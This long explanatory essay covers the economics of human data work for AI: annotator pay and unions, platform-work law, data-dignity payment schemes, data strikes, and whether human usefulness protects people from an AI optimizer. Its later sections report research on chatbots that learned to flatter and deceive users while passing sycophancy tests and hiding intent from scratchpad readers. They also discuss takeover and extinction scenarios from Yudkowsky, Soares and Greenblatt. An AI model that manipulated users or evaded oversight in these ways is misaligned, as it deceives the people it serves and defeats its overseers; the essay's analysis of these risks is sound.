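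One PhD scientist's experience fits this account. The vendor recruited people with doctorates as experts in biology, but later put them on the same tasks as everyone else. The scientist said people got the same pay whatever they did. The experts' knowledge was still rare, but the tasks no longer required it, so the vendor could replace them with almost anyone.

Bargaining power also helps explain why people stay in jobs they complain about. Respondents valued working from home and choosing their hours, and many wanted to keep their jobs if pay and conditions improved. A mother in Pennsylvania worked while her daughter napped because childcare cost too much. Thirty-four percent of respondents had a disability. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a European survey of more than 5,000 data workers on online platforms. The survey found many highly educated people who had trouble getting other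 jobs, such as migrants and people caring for relatives.

For these workers, flexibility is a benefit that an office job may not offer. But few other employers would take them on the same terms, so their outside option, o, is low, and a vendor can use this to pay them less. A vendor could let people choose their hours and still pay for every hour it keeps them on call and allow them to appeal suspensions.

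The doctor's advantage lasts only until a model can do the work as well for less than the $90 an hour the clinic pays.

### What workers have won together

When one rater refuses a task, the rater loses that work and the buyer loses almost nothing. If most raters refuse together, the buyer cannot readily replace them, so r rises for all of them.

Google's search raters won their first raise in 2023 with the support of the Alphabet Workers Union. Some had earned as little as $10 an hour, and their pay rose to $14, with $15 promised by the end of the year. Google had depended on their ratings for years, but that alone had not raised their pay. In 2024, Accenture staff who worked on Google's help pages won a contract that guarantees remote work, 30 days' notice of layoffs and six weeks of severance pay. It also bans software that tracks keystrokes and mouse movements. The group Turkopticon has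 helped workers on Mechanical Turk press for improvements without a formal contract.

These gains are small and uneven. GlobalLogic raters campaigning for standard pay and paid leave say the company has retaliated against them. Vendors can also move the work. Kirn Gill II, a Telus rater in Missouri who earned $14 an hour when the state minimum was $13.75, expected to lose the job once the minimum rose to $15. Remote workers who have never met and have signed secrecy agreements find it hard even to learn that others have the same problem.

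Workers in one country can lose projects to workers in another, so some are organizing across borders. An international alliance of content moderators' unions has published eight protocols for safe moderation. Data Workers United, a new initiative described in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, December 2026), aims to connect data workers in many countries and support their disputes, but it is too new to have results.

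### Courts and platform-work law

Workers' rights depend on whether they count as employees. Nineteen percent of the American respondents who gave their status were independent contractors, who have no legal right to a minimum wage, overtime pay or insurance for injuries at work. Several annotators sued Scale AI in 2024 and 2025, arguing that it controlled their work so closely that they were employees. Scale said it complies with the law and offers flexible work. The US Department of Labor had also opened an investigation of the company but dropped it in May 2025.

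Delivery workers have taken such cases further. Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that couriers for the food delivery app Glovo were employees, and the authorities are now seeking €450 million in contributions and fines (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to dismiss drivers. These rulings show that courts will look past the wording of a contract, but such cases take years. The median respondent in the American survey had been with their employer for one year, so an annotator will probably have left long before a case ends.

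The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 is meant to spare workers these lawsuits. Under the directive, a platform that directs how someone works counts as that person's employer until it can show that it isn't. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems evaluate them, and only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) adds that workers can contest decisions that affect their conditions. A right to human review would matter a great deal to annotators. When Human Rights Watch surveyed platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had shut them out at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared.

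Only four member states wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of December 2, 2026, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted laws by December 1. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) lists with them. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft. The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that missed the deadline, as it fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay on a whistleblower protection law. Even when every country complies, the directive will cover only work done inside the EU, so it will not protect a labeler in Nairobi whose client is in Paris.

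On June 12, 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labor standards, adopted its first treaty on platform work by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) notes that the treaty covers online tasks such as data labeling and content moderation. The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) also requires governments to divide responsibility between platforms and the intermediaries that supply their workers. This addresses clients blaming their subcontractors, at least where the client or the vendor counts as a platform. The treaty defines platforms as using automated decision-making, so an outsourcing center where supervisors assign the work may not count as one.

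The treaty gives workers a right to leave a situation that they reasonably believe puts their life or health in imminent and serious danger. *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (De Stefano, 2026) argues that this right lets online workers stop working with harmful content. De Stefano advised the workers' side in the negotiations. A government might read "imminent and serious" more narrowly, because trauma from such material often builds up over months. Workers can also ask for a written explanation of automated decisions that seriously harm their access to work, and for a review of suspensions and withheld pay.

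The treaty does not bind any country yet. It takes effect a year after two countries ratify it, so it cannot be in force before June 2027, and it will bind only the countries that have ratified it. Unions in Mauritius met the country's labor minister in September to press for ratification, according to BWI's *Mauritius*.

The protections are weakest on pay. Countries must guarantee the minimum wage only to platform workers who are employees, and need only consider whether to extend it to the self-employed. The text doesn't mention waiting time or qualification tests, so a government could meet all its obligations while self-employed labelers spend unpaid hours each week on both.

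## Proposals to pay people for their data

Unlike annotators, most people whose posts, photos and clicks train AI systems are not paid for them. Data dignity is the proposal that companies credit these people, pay them and give them a say in what happens to their data.

### From Lanier to data as labor

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued in the 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?* that people should be paid for their data. One of Lanier's examples is machine translation. Programs that appear to replace translators were trained on translators' earlier work, but those translators earn nothing when the programs run. Lanier proposed that computer networks keep a permanent record of where information came from, so that people could receive small payments whenever others used theirs.

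In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, including Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl, argue that companies treat data as capital, something they create by watching people. Treating it at least partly as labor, they argue, would give people a fairer share of the gains and a reason to supply better data. In *Radical Markets*, published the same year, Weyl and the legal scholar Eric Posner called for data unions that would negotiate with technology companies on behalf of their members.

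Suppose a cook posts a recipe for flatbread, and a chatbot later answers a question about flatbread. Under data dignity, the chatbot's company would estimate how much the recipe contributed to the answer and credit the cook with a share of what the customer paid. No cook could check the estimate or negotiate the share alone, so the cook would join an organization that licenses the recipes of perhaps 100,000 cooks, audits the company and collects the money. Lanier and Weyl call such organizations "mediators of individual data."

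The hardest step in paying a cook for a recipe is estimating how much it contributed to a model's answer. Thousands of similar recipes adjust the same parameters during training, so no part of the model comes from one cook. The exact test would be to retrain the model without the recipe, but nobody will do that for a single recipe. A paper on the OECD's AI policy site describes licensing and attribution as partial remedies that are hard to scale or standardize.

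### Why one person's data is cheap

One explanation for the low price of data is monopsony, a market with a single buyer. Suppose ten people would each sell a month of their location records, the first for at least $1, the second for at least $2 and so on up to $10, and each person's records are worth $8 to a company. If several companies competed, the price would rise to about $8 and eight people would sell. A single buyer that must pay everyone the same price does best by offering $4. Only four people sell, but the company makes $4 on each, or $16 in total, compared with $15 if it offered $5.

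Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues call the dominant platforms "data monopsonists" and expect them to resist paying for data they now get for free. The researchers propose countering this with more competition, a data labor movement and regulation.

Competition works in this example only because each person's records are worth $8 no matter what the others sell. But people's data usually overlaps. If a map app already receives speeds from forty phones in a traffic jam, a forty-first adds almost nothing, so the price of its data would stay near zero even if ten apps competed for it.

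Overlap between people's data also creates externalities, which are costs or benefits to people outside a deal. Suppose two sisters share a genetic risk. If an insurer learned of it, each sister would lose $30, or $60 in total, and the insurer would gain only $40. But one sister could still sell her DNA data for $35 and come out $5 ahead, while the other would lose $30 and receive nothing. If each sister expects the other to sell, she expects to lose her privacy anyway, so she would accept as little as $1 for her own data.

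### Pricing data by what it adds

The usual way to price an input is by its marginal contribution, the value it adds to what is already there. This works poorly when people's data overlaps. Suppose Ana and Ben hold identical photos of a rare owl, and Chloe has the only recording of its call. To a company that makes a bird identification app, the photos are worth $60 and the recording $40. The company would lose nothing if Ana or Ben withdrew alone, because it would still have the other's photos. Paying each person what the company would lose if they withdrew gives Chloe $40 and the other two nothing, although the photos are worth more than the recording.

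The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, avoids this by averaging a person's marginal contribution over every order in which the contributors could have joined:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(those before i, plus i) − v(those before i)]

Here v is the value of a group's data, and φᵢ is person i's payment. Three people can join in six orders.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
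|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana joins before Ben (three orders) | $60 | $0 | $40 | $100 |
| Ben joins before Ana (three orders) | $0 | $60 | $40 | $100 |
| Shapley value | $30 | $30 | $40 | $100 |
| Company's loss if only this person withdraws | $0 | $0 | $40 | |

The payments now add up to the full value of the data, and Ana and Ben share the $60 equally. If a thousand people had the same photos, each would get six cents.

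This calculation leaves nothing for the company, whose engineers and computers also contribute. If the company counts as a fourth contributor and the data is worth nothing without it, the company's Shapley value is $60, Chloe's falls to $20, and Ana and Ben get $10 each. The formula doesn't determine who should count as a contributor, but that choice affects the payments in this example more than anything else.

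Calculating an exact answer also takes a lot of computation, because it requires the value of every possible group of contributors. There are eight groups for three people and over a billion for thirty. Developers can estimate the answer from smaller models or from a sample of the orders in which contributors could be added, but contributors would find the result very hard to check.

### How much there is to share

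Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion at an annual rate. If the company shared 10 percent of that equally among the world's roughly 5 billion internet users, each would receive

$6.8 billion / 5 billion ≈ $1.36 a year.

Sharing all of its revenue would give each person $13.60. To pay everyone $100 a month from 10 percent of their revenue, AI companies would need combined revenue of $60 trillion a year, about half of the world's economic output.

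Payments become large only when few people share them. Divided among the 482,000 books in Anthropic's recent copyright settlement, the same $6.8 billion would come to about $14,000 per book each year. Payments to everyone would be token amounts, and AI revenue would have to grow enormously before they could provide a real income.

### Who gets paid now

In July 2026 a federal judge approved a settlement in which Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, for using pirated copies to train Claude. It is the largest copyright recovery on record, according to a lawyer for the authors. AP (2026) reported that authors or publishers had claimed about 91 percent of the books. The one-time payment is about 2 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue.

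Anthropic's settlement of $3,000 per book does not establish a price for training data. An earlier judge in the case had ruled that training on copyrighted books was legal but that taking millions of them from pirate websites was not. Under that ruling, a company that buys a secondhand copy for $10 and scans it owes the author nothing. Anthropic's legal risk explains the $3,000 better than the books' value for training Claude does, since American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone willfully infringes. The settlement also sets the same amount for every book, regardless of how much it contributed.

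By default, the author and the publisher of a book split the payment equally, as Penguin Random House explains to its authors. An author with one title would get about $1,500. The publisher Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles in the settlement and expects about $21 million, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Some authors consider even the full payment small compared with the threat they see from AI, Veltman reported for NPR in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (2026).

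Dividing the money has also been slow. The first payments were planned for the week of November 23, 2026, fourteen months after preliminary approval, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, and they cover only about 70 percent of each award. According to Hershberger's *Widespread Problems as Authors Receive Anthropic Settlement Notices* (2026), this installment is about $2,204 a title and goes only to works whose rights holders all agree on the split. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) noted that some publishers had mistakenly claimed all the money for their books. Disputes that an administrator can't resolve go to a court-appointed official, according to The Authors Guild. These delays and disputes arose even with a fixed list of books, one price and owners who were mostly easy to find, and few forum posts have records that good.

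Licenses avoid the lawsuits, but the money goes to whoever controls the material. In 2024, HarperCollins offered authors of some older books $2,500 each, and took the same amount itself, for a three-year license to an AI company. The same year, Reuters reported that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its posts. Reddit kept the money, which came to about 80 cents a year for each of its roughly 73 million daily users at the time.

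Pay-per-crawl schemes let website owners charge AI companies' crawlers for each page they request. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, began testing one in July 2025. The owner sets the price, and a crawler that doesn't pay doesn't get the page. At a tenth of a cent per request, a site would earn $1,000 from a million requests. A company needs to buy an old page only once for training, because it can reuse its copy for free. These schemes therefore suit news and other pages that crawlers must fetch repeatedly.

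| Arrangement | Payment | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic settlement | About $3,000 a book, once | By default, half to the author and half to the publisher |
| HarperCollins license | $5,000 a book for three years | Half to the author, half to the publisher |
| Reddit's license to Google | About $60 million a year | Reddit |
| Pay-per-crawl | A set price for each page request | The owner of the website |

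In every case, the money goes to whoever holds a legal right to the data or controls access to it. Authors get a share because publishing contracts and copyright law already entitled them to one. People who post on forums usually grant the site broad rights to their posts when they sign up, so the site can sell access without asking them.

### Is scrolling work?

Lanier and Weyl's supporters say this is unfair because users have done some of the work. In *Are We Horses?*, Kim and Vincent (2026) ask whether people on digital platforms are more like horses that leave manure behind or workers who help create value. They answer that scrolling, clicking and solving reCAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots, can be a thin form of labor. They care less about who owns the data than about whether platforms use it on fair terms. They draw on debates about household production and unconscionable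 contracts, which are so one-sided that courts may refuse to enforce them.

Most people would hesitate to describe producing data as work. Work, in the ordinary sense, takes effort and has a claim on a person's time that other people respect. A driver whose phone reports its speed to a map app makes no extra effort and doesn't have to set aside time for it. By that standard, most clicks are not work, though writing a careful answer on a forum might be.

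Labor law lets workers form unions and strike because a worker usually needs the job more than the employer needs that worker, and because employment contracts leave many later decisions to the employer, not because the work is tiring. A driver who supplies data to a map company is in a similar position. The driver would lose a useful map by leaving, at no loss to the company, and the terms of use may let the company find new uses for the data years later. If weak bargaining power justifies legal protection, users have some claim to that protection whether or not scrolling counts as work.

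This argument is better than the one from effort, though it supports a right to organize more than it supports a wage. Someone who loses a job can lose their home, while losing a map app is mostly a nuisance, and the driver already gets the map in return for the data. The legal category still matters because competition law generally forbids independent sellers from agreeing on a price but exempts employees' unions. A data union would probably need a similar exemption.

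### Objections to payment

Paying for data could reduce privacy. People who are short of money would sell first, and, like the sister with the DNA data, they would often be selling facts about others. Supporters can reply that companies already collect much of this data without paying, and that a union could refuse deals that individual members would accept. A union that included both sisters would turn down the insurer's $40 because its members stood to lose $60. But it could protect them only if almost everyone with the same information joined.

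Payment also changes what people supply. Suppose the bird app's maker divides the full $100 among contributors by Shapley value, and Ana opens a second account with the same photos. Three accounts now hold the same photos and receive $20 each, so Ana makes $40 instead of $30 and Ben loses $10. Other people might have a chatbot write thousands of posts, and the company would pay for text it could have generated itself. Buyers can check for fraud, but checking costs money. It may be worthwhile for a doctor's case notes, but not for a post worth a fraction of a cent.

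Payments based on contribution would also be very unequal. Someone who has never published anything would receive little or nothing, even if they lost their job to AI trained on other people's writing. Supporters can fairly answer that contributors now usually get nothing while shareholders keep the gains. A union could instead pay all its members the same amount, but the more people it included, the closer each payment would come to $1.36 and the less it would reflect anyone's contribution.

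### Data strikes

If companies won't pay, people might be able to put pressure on them. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes three methods: people can withhold or delete their data (a data strike), feed a system misleading data, or give their data to a competitor.

In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated strikes against a film recommendation system. They removed the strikers' ratings from two real datasets, retrained the system and measured how much of the benefit of personalized recommendations disappeared. The strikers could still use the system but received the same generic list as any new visitor.

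| When 30 percent of users strike | Smaller dataset | Larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Number of strikers | 1,800 | 41,400 |
| Benefit lost across all users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Benefit lost by users who did not strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

In the larger dataset, most of the harm fell on the strikers. Other users were barely affected, because the remaining ratings covered nearly the same tastes. A commercial service has far more users than either dataset. According to Quartz, 30 percent of Netflix's subscribers would be about 55 million people.

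Boycotts, in which customers leave the service altogether, did much more damage than strikes. On the smaller dataset, a 30 percent boycott cut a measure of successful recommendations from 77.4 to 53.9 percent, while a strike of the same size cut it only to 76.7 percent. The simulation may understate the effect of a strike because it doesn't include customers who later quit because the recommendations got worse.

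Groups with unusual tastes have more influence within their own niche. When half the horror fans went on strike, recommendations worsened about seven times as much for the remaining horror fans as for everyone else. The same should apply to specialists whose knowledge is rare in training data, though a strike would then hurt their own peers most.

Strikes against language models are harder still, since companies already hold copies of old posts and train on trillions of tokens. Deleting an account achieves little unless the law also makes the company retrain or delete its models. Vincent and colleagues cite a precedent from 2021, when the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete both its customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them. Many people never ask for deletion. In one study of people who had left the dating app Grindr, only a minority had tried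 to close their accounts or remove their data.

Giving data to a competitor may work better than withholding it. Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage”*, simulated this for two recommendation tasks and two classification tasks. When 20 percent of users gave their data to a small competitor, the competitor got at least 80 percent of the way to the best possible performance on every task. Because returns to data diminish, the small company gains far more from the data than the big one would lose without it. People don't have to leave the big company, since both companies can use copies of the same data.

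Still, the small company would also need computing power and customers, and nothing obliges it to treat its helpers better once it has grown.

Real campaigns have mostly been protests by customers. *Why Facebook users' "strikes" don't work (and how can we fix them)?* (2018) cites a 2009 user strike over the terms of service of Tuenti, a Spanish social network, and a 2015 revolt by Reddit users over an employee's dismissal. In early 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to stop using ChatGPT and claimed 1.5 million participants, well under 1 percent of the product's users. In such cases, the effect of lost data is hard to separate from that of lost revenue and bad publicity. Kim and Vincent write that strikes and unions might give users "modest forms of bargaining power". Vincent called them a powerful tool in a university announcement, Miller's *New Research Challenges Tech Giants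 to Recognize Users as Laborers, Not Byproducts*, but the evidence so far fits the more cautious description.

### What a data union could win

A union could help people who hold the same data by ending the competition between them. In the owl photo example, Ana and Ben received $10 each when the company was counted as a contributor. If they refuse to sell separately, they count as one contributor, and the company would lose $60 without them. Their joint Shapley value therefore rises from $20 to $30.

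The gain disappears if one outsider has the same photos, because Ana and Ben then get $10 between them whether or not they form a union. Good enough synthetic photos would have a similar effect. A data union therefore needs nearly everyone who holds a certain kind of data, and the data must be hard for a machine to imitate. RadicalxChange's *Sectoral Data Bargaining* proposes that people cooperate to produce and control unique datasets that are among the best in their industries. Patients with a rare disease or the nurses in one country's hospitals might manage this, but the writers of ordinary web pages probably couldn't.

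A Dutch data union, the Datavakbond, has existed since 2018, but the clearest successes have come from groups with other sources of power. Hollywood actors won rules on consent and payment for digital replicas in 2023 by striking for about four months, and studios could not replace their work from an archive. Three authors brought a class action against Anthropic and did not have to recruit the other members, because the settlement covered everyone who held rights to an eligible book unless they opted out. A data union would bargain much more easily if the law also enrolled its members by default and let them opt out.

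### Taxes and shared ownership

A tax can distribute money from AI without anyone having to trace whose data contributed to it. If the US government collected 10 percent of Anthropic's revenue and divided it equally among about 340 million residents, each would get $20 a year. People in other countries, whose writing trained the same models, would get nothing. The sum is small because it comes from one company, but a tax could also apply to businesses that profit from using AI, such as an insurer that automates its claims department. Royalties on training data would not capture most of that profit.

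Under shared ownership, a public fund could hold shares in many companies and pay every resident an equal dividend, as Alaska's fund does from the state's oil wealth. Alaskans received $1,000 each in 2025, whether or not they had worked in the oil industry. If synthetic data halved the price of human data, people who lived on data payments would lose half their income. People with a stake in the companies would probably gain, because the companies' costs would fall.

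Taxes and shared ownership are therefore a much better way than payment for data to support people whose work AI replaces. They reach people who contributed no data and can continue after companies no longer need human data. But profits fluctuate, and companies are good at avoiding taxes. A dividend also gives people no say in whether a company can train on their medical records or sell what it learns about them. Data unions and rights to delete data would still help give people that control, even if they never brought in much money.

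Payment for data, like a public dividend, can depend on government, even though people would earn it. Anthropic paid the authors in the settlement because copyright law gave them a claim the company could not ignore, and a government that can cut a dividend can also weaken copyright.

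## Whether being useful gives an optimizer a lasting reason to care

Unlike copyright or a dividend, an optimizer's need for people's input might protect them without any government's support. For that need to keep most people's lives going well, and to go on doing so, five things have to be true:

1. The optimizer has no cheaper substitute for what people supply.
2. It needs the input from many people.
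3. The input gets worse when the people who supply it live badly.
4. The optimizer can't get more of what it wants by manipulating those people.
5. People can withhold the input.

All five have to be true of the same input at the same time. If each had a 70 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, that would happen only 17 percent of the time.

### How much replacement is too much

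Old text, model judges and predicted preferences already replace much of what people supply. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, works out how far this replacement can go before an AI's need for people stops protecting them. In the model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources, and the AI places no value on people. The fraction of its full output that the AI could produce with all the resources and no human help is θ. If it gives people a share x and keeps their help, it produces 1 − x of its full output. It gains from sharing only if 1 − x is greater than θ, so it will never give people more than 1 − θ.

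How much people need depends on growth. By Mohseni's formula for human welfare, if AI makes resources five times as productive in people's hands, they need only a fifth of the resources to live as well as they did before AI. An AI that could produce 70 percent of its output alone might give up as much as 30 percent, which is more than the fifth people need. An AI that could produce 90 percent alone would give up at most 10 percent, leaving people worse off than if AI had never existed.

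A more capable AI would lose the same share of its output by doing without people, because capability raises its output with and without them in the same proportion. That share depends only on how independent the AI is of people. Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that this independence will grow, so the result could fail if new tasks for people kept appearing. Even while a good deal is possible, an AI with a much stronger bargaining position will pay only what it takes to keep people working.

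Mohseni's historical cases fit the model. Most American horses and mules disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria, which supply energy in most complex cells, after it acquired a chemical pathway that made them unnecessary.

### How many people an optimizer has to ask

Suppose an optimizer wants to know what share of people prefer one design to another. If it asks a random sample of n people, the 95 percent margin of error is at most about

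0.98 / √n.

With 1,000 respondents the margin of error is 3.1 percentage points, with 10,000 it is 1.0, and with a million it is 0.1. Adding 990,000 people to a sample of 10,000 therefore improves the estimate by less than a point. The size of the population hardly matters, so a sample of 1,000 is about as accurate for the whole world as for a city. If 55 percent of people prefer one design, a sample of 1,000 will show the wrong majority less than once in 1,000 tries.

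Getting separate answers for each group takes more people, but still only a small share of the world's population. Asking 1,000 speakers of each of the world's roughly 7,000 languages would take seven million people, or fewer than one in a thousand.

Random sampling works badly when few people know the answer. If one person in 100,000 has a disease, a random sample of a million includes about ten patients, and the margin of error for a question about them is 31 points. A company that wants to know how a treatment feels has to seek out patients, and each one's answer matters. The same is true of the knowledge held by a welder who can repair an obsolete reactor, or by villagers who know which local well goes bad in August.

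Rare knowledge can become common once someone sells it, though. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a test of what language models know in many languages, still relies on native speakers for material that isn't public. It offers them coauthorship or 50 to 70 cents for each question-and-answer pair. Someone who delivers 2,000 pairs earns $1,400 before small bonuses. After that, each extra thousand earns $50, or five cents a pair.

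An optimizer that wanted to please each person would have to learn from all of them. But it would already care about people, so its need to learn from them would not explain why it cares.

### Whether hardship spoils the input

Hardship can make people's work measurably worse. For *Do Financial Concerns Make Workers Less Productive?*, Kaur, Mullainathan and colleagues (2024) studied 408 low-income men in rural Odisha, India, who spent two weeks making disposable leaf plates during the season when farm work is scarce. The men earned a set amount per plate. Some received what they had earned so far four days before the end, while the others received everything on the last day.

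The men paid early immediately paid off debts and bought food and other essentials. From the next day, they made about 7 percent more plates than the others, with fewer mistakes. The gains were largest among the poorest, though the evidence on mistakes is weaker than on output. When the researchers raised the rate per plate instead, men worked faster but no more carefully, so motivation alone probably doesn't explain the result.

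Annotation also takes concentration, so an AI company might gain in the same way from easing its annotators' worries. But the size of the gain limits what the company will spend. If an hour of an annotator's work is worth $20 to the company, a 7 percent improvement is worth $1.40, and help that costs more than $1.40 an hour loses money. In Odisha, the employer got the improvement just by moving payday, which cost it almost nothing and left the men nearly as poor as before.

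A company can also get accuracy by checking work. It can mix in "golden questions", tasks whose answers it already knows, and tie pay to how workers answer them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies which payment rules encourage effort when the company can't observe it. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) describes managers who monitor annotators, withhold pay for work they reject and see annotators as opponents trying to cheat. It also cites research suggesting that communicating with workers improves both their conditions and the data, so harsh treatment may not be the more profitable choice, though many vendors evidently still use it.

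Checks of this kind don't guarantee that a person did the work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a survey in which 34 percent of participants on Prolific, a platform for paid studies, said they used language models to answer open-ended questions. A company that pays human rates for a language model's answers has some reason to treat people better, but at least as much reason to buy the answers directly from the model's provider.

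And some inputs don't require people to live well at all. A system that learns to treat burns needs burn patients.

### When manipulation pays

An optimizer that needs to know whether a bridge is cracked has no reason to mislead the inspector, because that would only make the report less accurate. But if its goal is approval, attention or money, changing people's minds can work as well as serving them.

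Such manipulation can be hard to detect. Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to flatter and deceive simulated users, yet on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language they often scored no worse than before the training, and sometimes better. When the researchers let the models reason in a hidden scratchpad, the models mostly justified whatever the training had rewarded, so someone reading the scratchpad for a plan to manipulate the user might not have found one.

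The inputs that are safest from manipulation are usually the easiest to replace, which weakens the argument that an optimizer will care about people because it depends on them. An optimizer that needs to know whether a bridge is sound gains nothing by misleading a human inspector, but it could have a machine inspect the bridge instead. Approval and purchases have to come from people, but manipulation can increase them. A patient's account of pain is an exception when the goal is a correct diagnosis, because only the patient can give it and distorting it would make the diagnosis less accurate. If the goal is a high satisfaction score, the optimizer may still gain by manipulating the patient.

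### The power to refuse

A farmer feeds a horse because a starving horse pulls badly, so the horse gets fed even though it has no bargaining power. But the farmer has no reason to do more than keep it useful. People who supply an AI with data, feedback or attention have to be able to refuse to supply it if they are to get more than that basic upkeep.

People who supply information are badly placed to bargain over it. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, point out that competition among sellers pushes the price of information toward zero because it is so cheap to copy. They want journalists, researchers and other producers to bargain through organizations much like data unions. If they are right that people supply better data when they have a stake in the gains, AI companies would benefit too.

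Even if sellers organize, AI companies may not need to buy from them. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that publishers may have little bargaining power if AI companies can do without licenses. It also notes that Google did not let publishers opt out of its AI summaries without leaving its search engine, so a publisher that refused would have lost its visitors from search.

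Mohseni proves that if an AI can buy an input from any of several identical groups, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs the input. In a worked example, a small group that controls something the AI can't get elsewhere stays better off than it was before AI until the AI is almost independent. Everyone else has to rely on the AI's goodwill much sooner. In today's industry, the small group would more likely be chipmakers than annotators.

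### Why people are rarely the most efficient means

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, think usefulness fails to protect people for a more basic reason, which is that people are almost never the most efficient way for an AI to get what it wants. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an AI that values symmetry. People would provide some, since they have two matching sides and make many wheels, but the AI could get more by rearranging the same matter into more symmetrical things. Even if it had a strange notion of symmetry that ranked people very highly, it could clone the most symmetrical person and store the copies using few resources.

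Their example of that last step is the egg industry. Nobody has a more efficient way to make eggs than hens, and factory farms have responded by keeping hens in terrible conditions and breeding them to lay faster. The pressure to treat hens better comes from people who care about hens, not from the demand for eggs.

The comparison with hens is most convincing for inputs that an optimizer can easily count or check, as a farmer can count eggs. It is less convincing for skilled work that depends on cooperation, because a programmer held in a cage could hide faults in the code.

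Trade might protect people, since both sides can gain from it even when one is worse at everything, a result economists call comparative advantage. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky (2024) gives an example of two countries that trade hot dogs for buns. Trade cuts the more productive country's work from 26 hours to 25 and the other's from 50 to 45. But this only shows that trading is better than not trading. The stronger country might instead take the weaker one's land, which could be worth far more than an hour of work. An AI might likewise get more from the land and energy that keep people alive than from anything people could sell it.

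Being fascinating or historically important doesn't protect people much either, according to *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from the same supplement. An AI that valued interesting minds could build more interesting ones, and an AI that valued its history could keep preserved brains or a digital file.

This is hard to dispute for goals that have nothing to do with people. The efficiency argument shows that usefulness is a poor safeguard, but it does not settle what AI will value, because developers do not choose goals at random.

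### Living people as a source of information

Living people can often answer questions that existing records don't cover, and they keep inventing new things. An AI that expected to meet intelligent aliens one day might also want to study how intelligent life develops, and human history would be its only detailed example. Since it might be unable to reverse human extinction, it could keep people alive in case they turned out to be useful.

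The AI would have to compare living people with the best possible records. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that people will someday reveal something worth 1,000 units to the AI. That chance is worth 10 units in expectation. But if good records and a few people raised later from stored DNA would reveal the same thing nine times out of ten, keeping everyone alive adds only 1 unit, and the AI would do it only if the resources needed were worth less than that to it.

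The AI could also study other animals or other AI systems, and it would probably learn less from each further year of studying people. For many questions about people in general, a sample of a few thousand would be enough. The AI also wouldn't need to keep its subjects content, and it might cause a famine in order to understand famine.

### Caring a little

People might instead survive because an AI cares about them slightly and can keep them alive with little sacrifice. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has roughly estimated that sacrifice for futures in which misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power. He estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the systems' industrial expansion by less than a month, which would lose them less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach.

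Greenblatt thinks it about 85 percent likely that the systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about 20 percent likely that a small motive would not be enough. That leaves a chance of roughly 70 percent that a small motive exists and prevents mass death from industrial expansion. People could also die in the takeover itself, or because some AI systems actively wanted to harm them. Overall, Greenblatt puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 percent. If people escape extinction, about 35 percent of them still die on average, so the expected share of deaths is

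25% + 75% × 35% ≈ 51%.

Greenblatt calls the subject very speculative, and the inputs are guesses, useful mainly for separating the reasons people might survive. Greenblatt gives slightly more weight to trade than to kindness. In a trade, aliens or other AI systems that care about people might pay an AI to keep them alive. That AI would have an instrumental reason to do so, but it would not need any human input, and it would be paid only because someone else cared about people.

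An AI would need a reason to spare people even if doing so took very few of its resources. Yudkowsky calculates that an AI that enclosed the sun to collect its energy would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion by letting sunlight through to Earth. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and he does not give $77 to everyone who would like it. Greenblatt agrees that an AI would need some motive. A reply to Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that, with so few resources at stake, even a tiny preference about people would decide the matter, though that includes a preference for their death.

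The case for expecting slight kindness from an optimizer is based on people, the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed. Many people care a little about animals that can do nothing for them, although evolution did not specifically select for this. But humans are a single example, and the hens in factory farms show how little such care can protect animals when it competes with something else.

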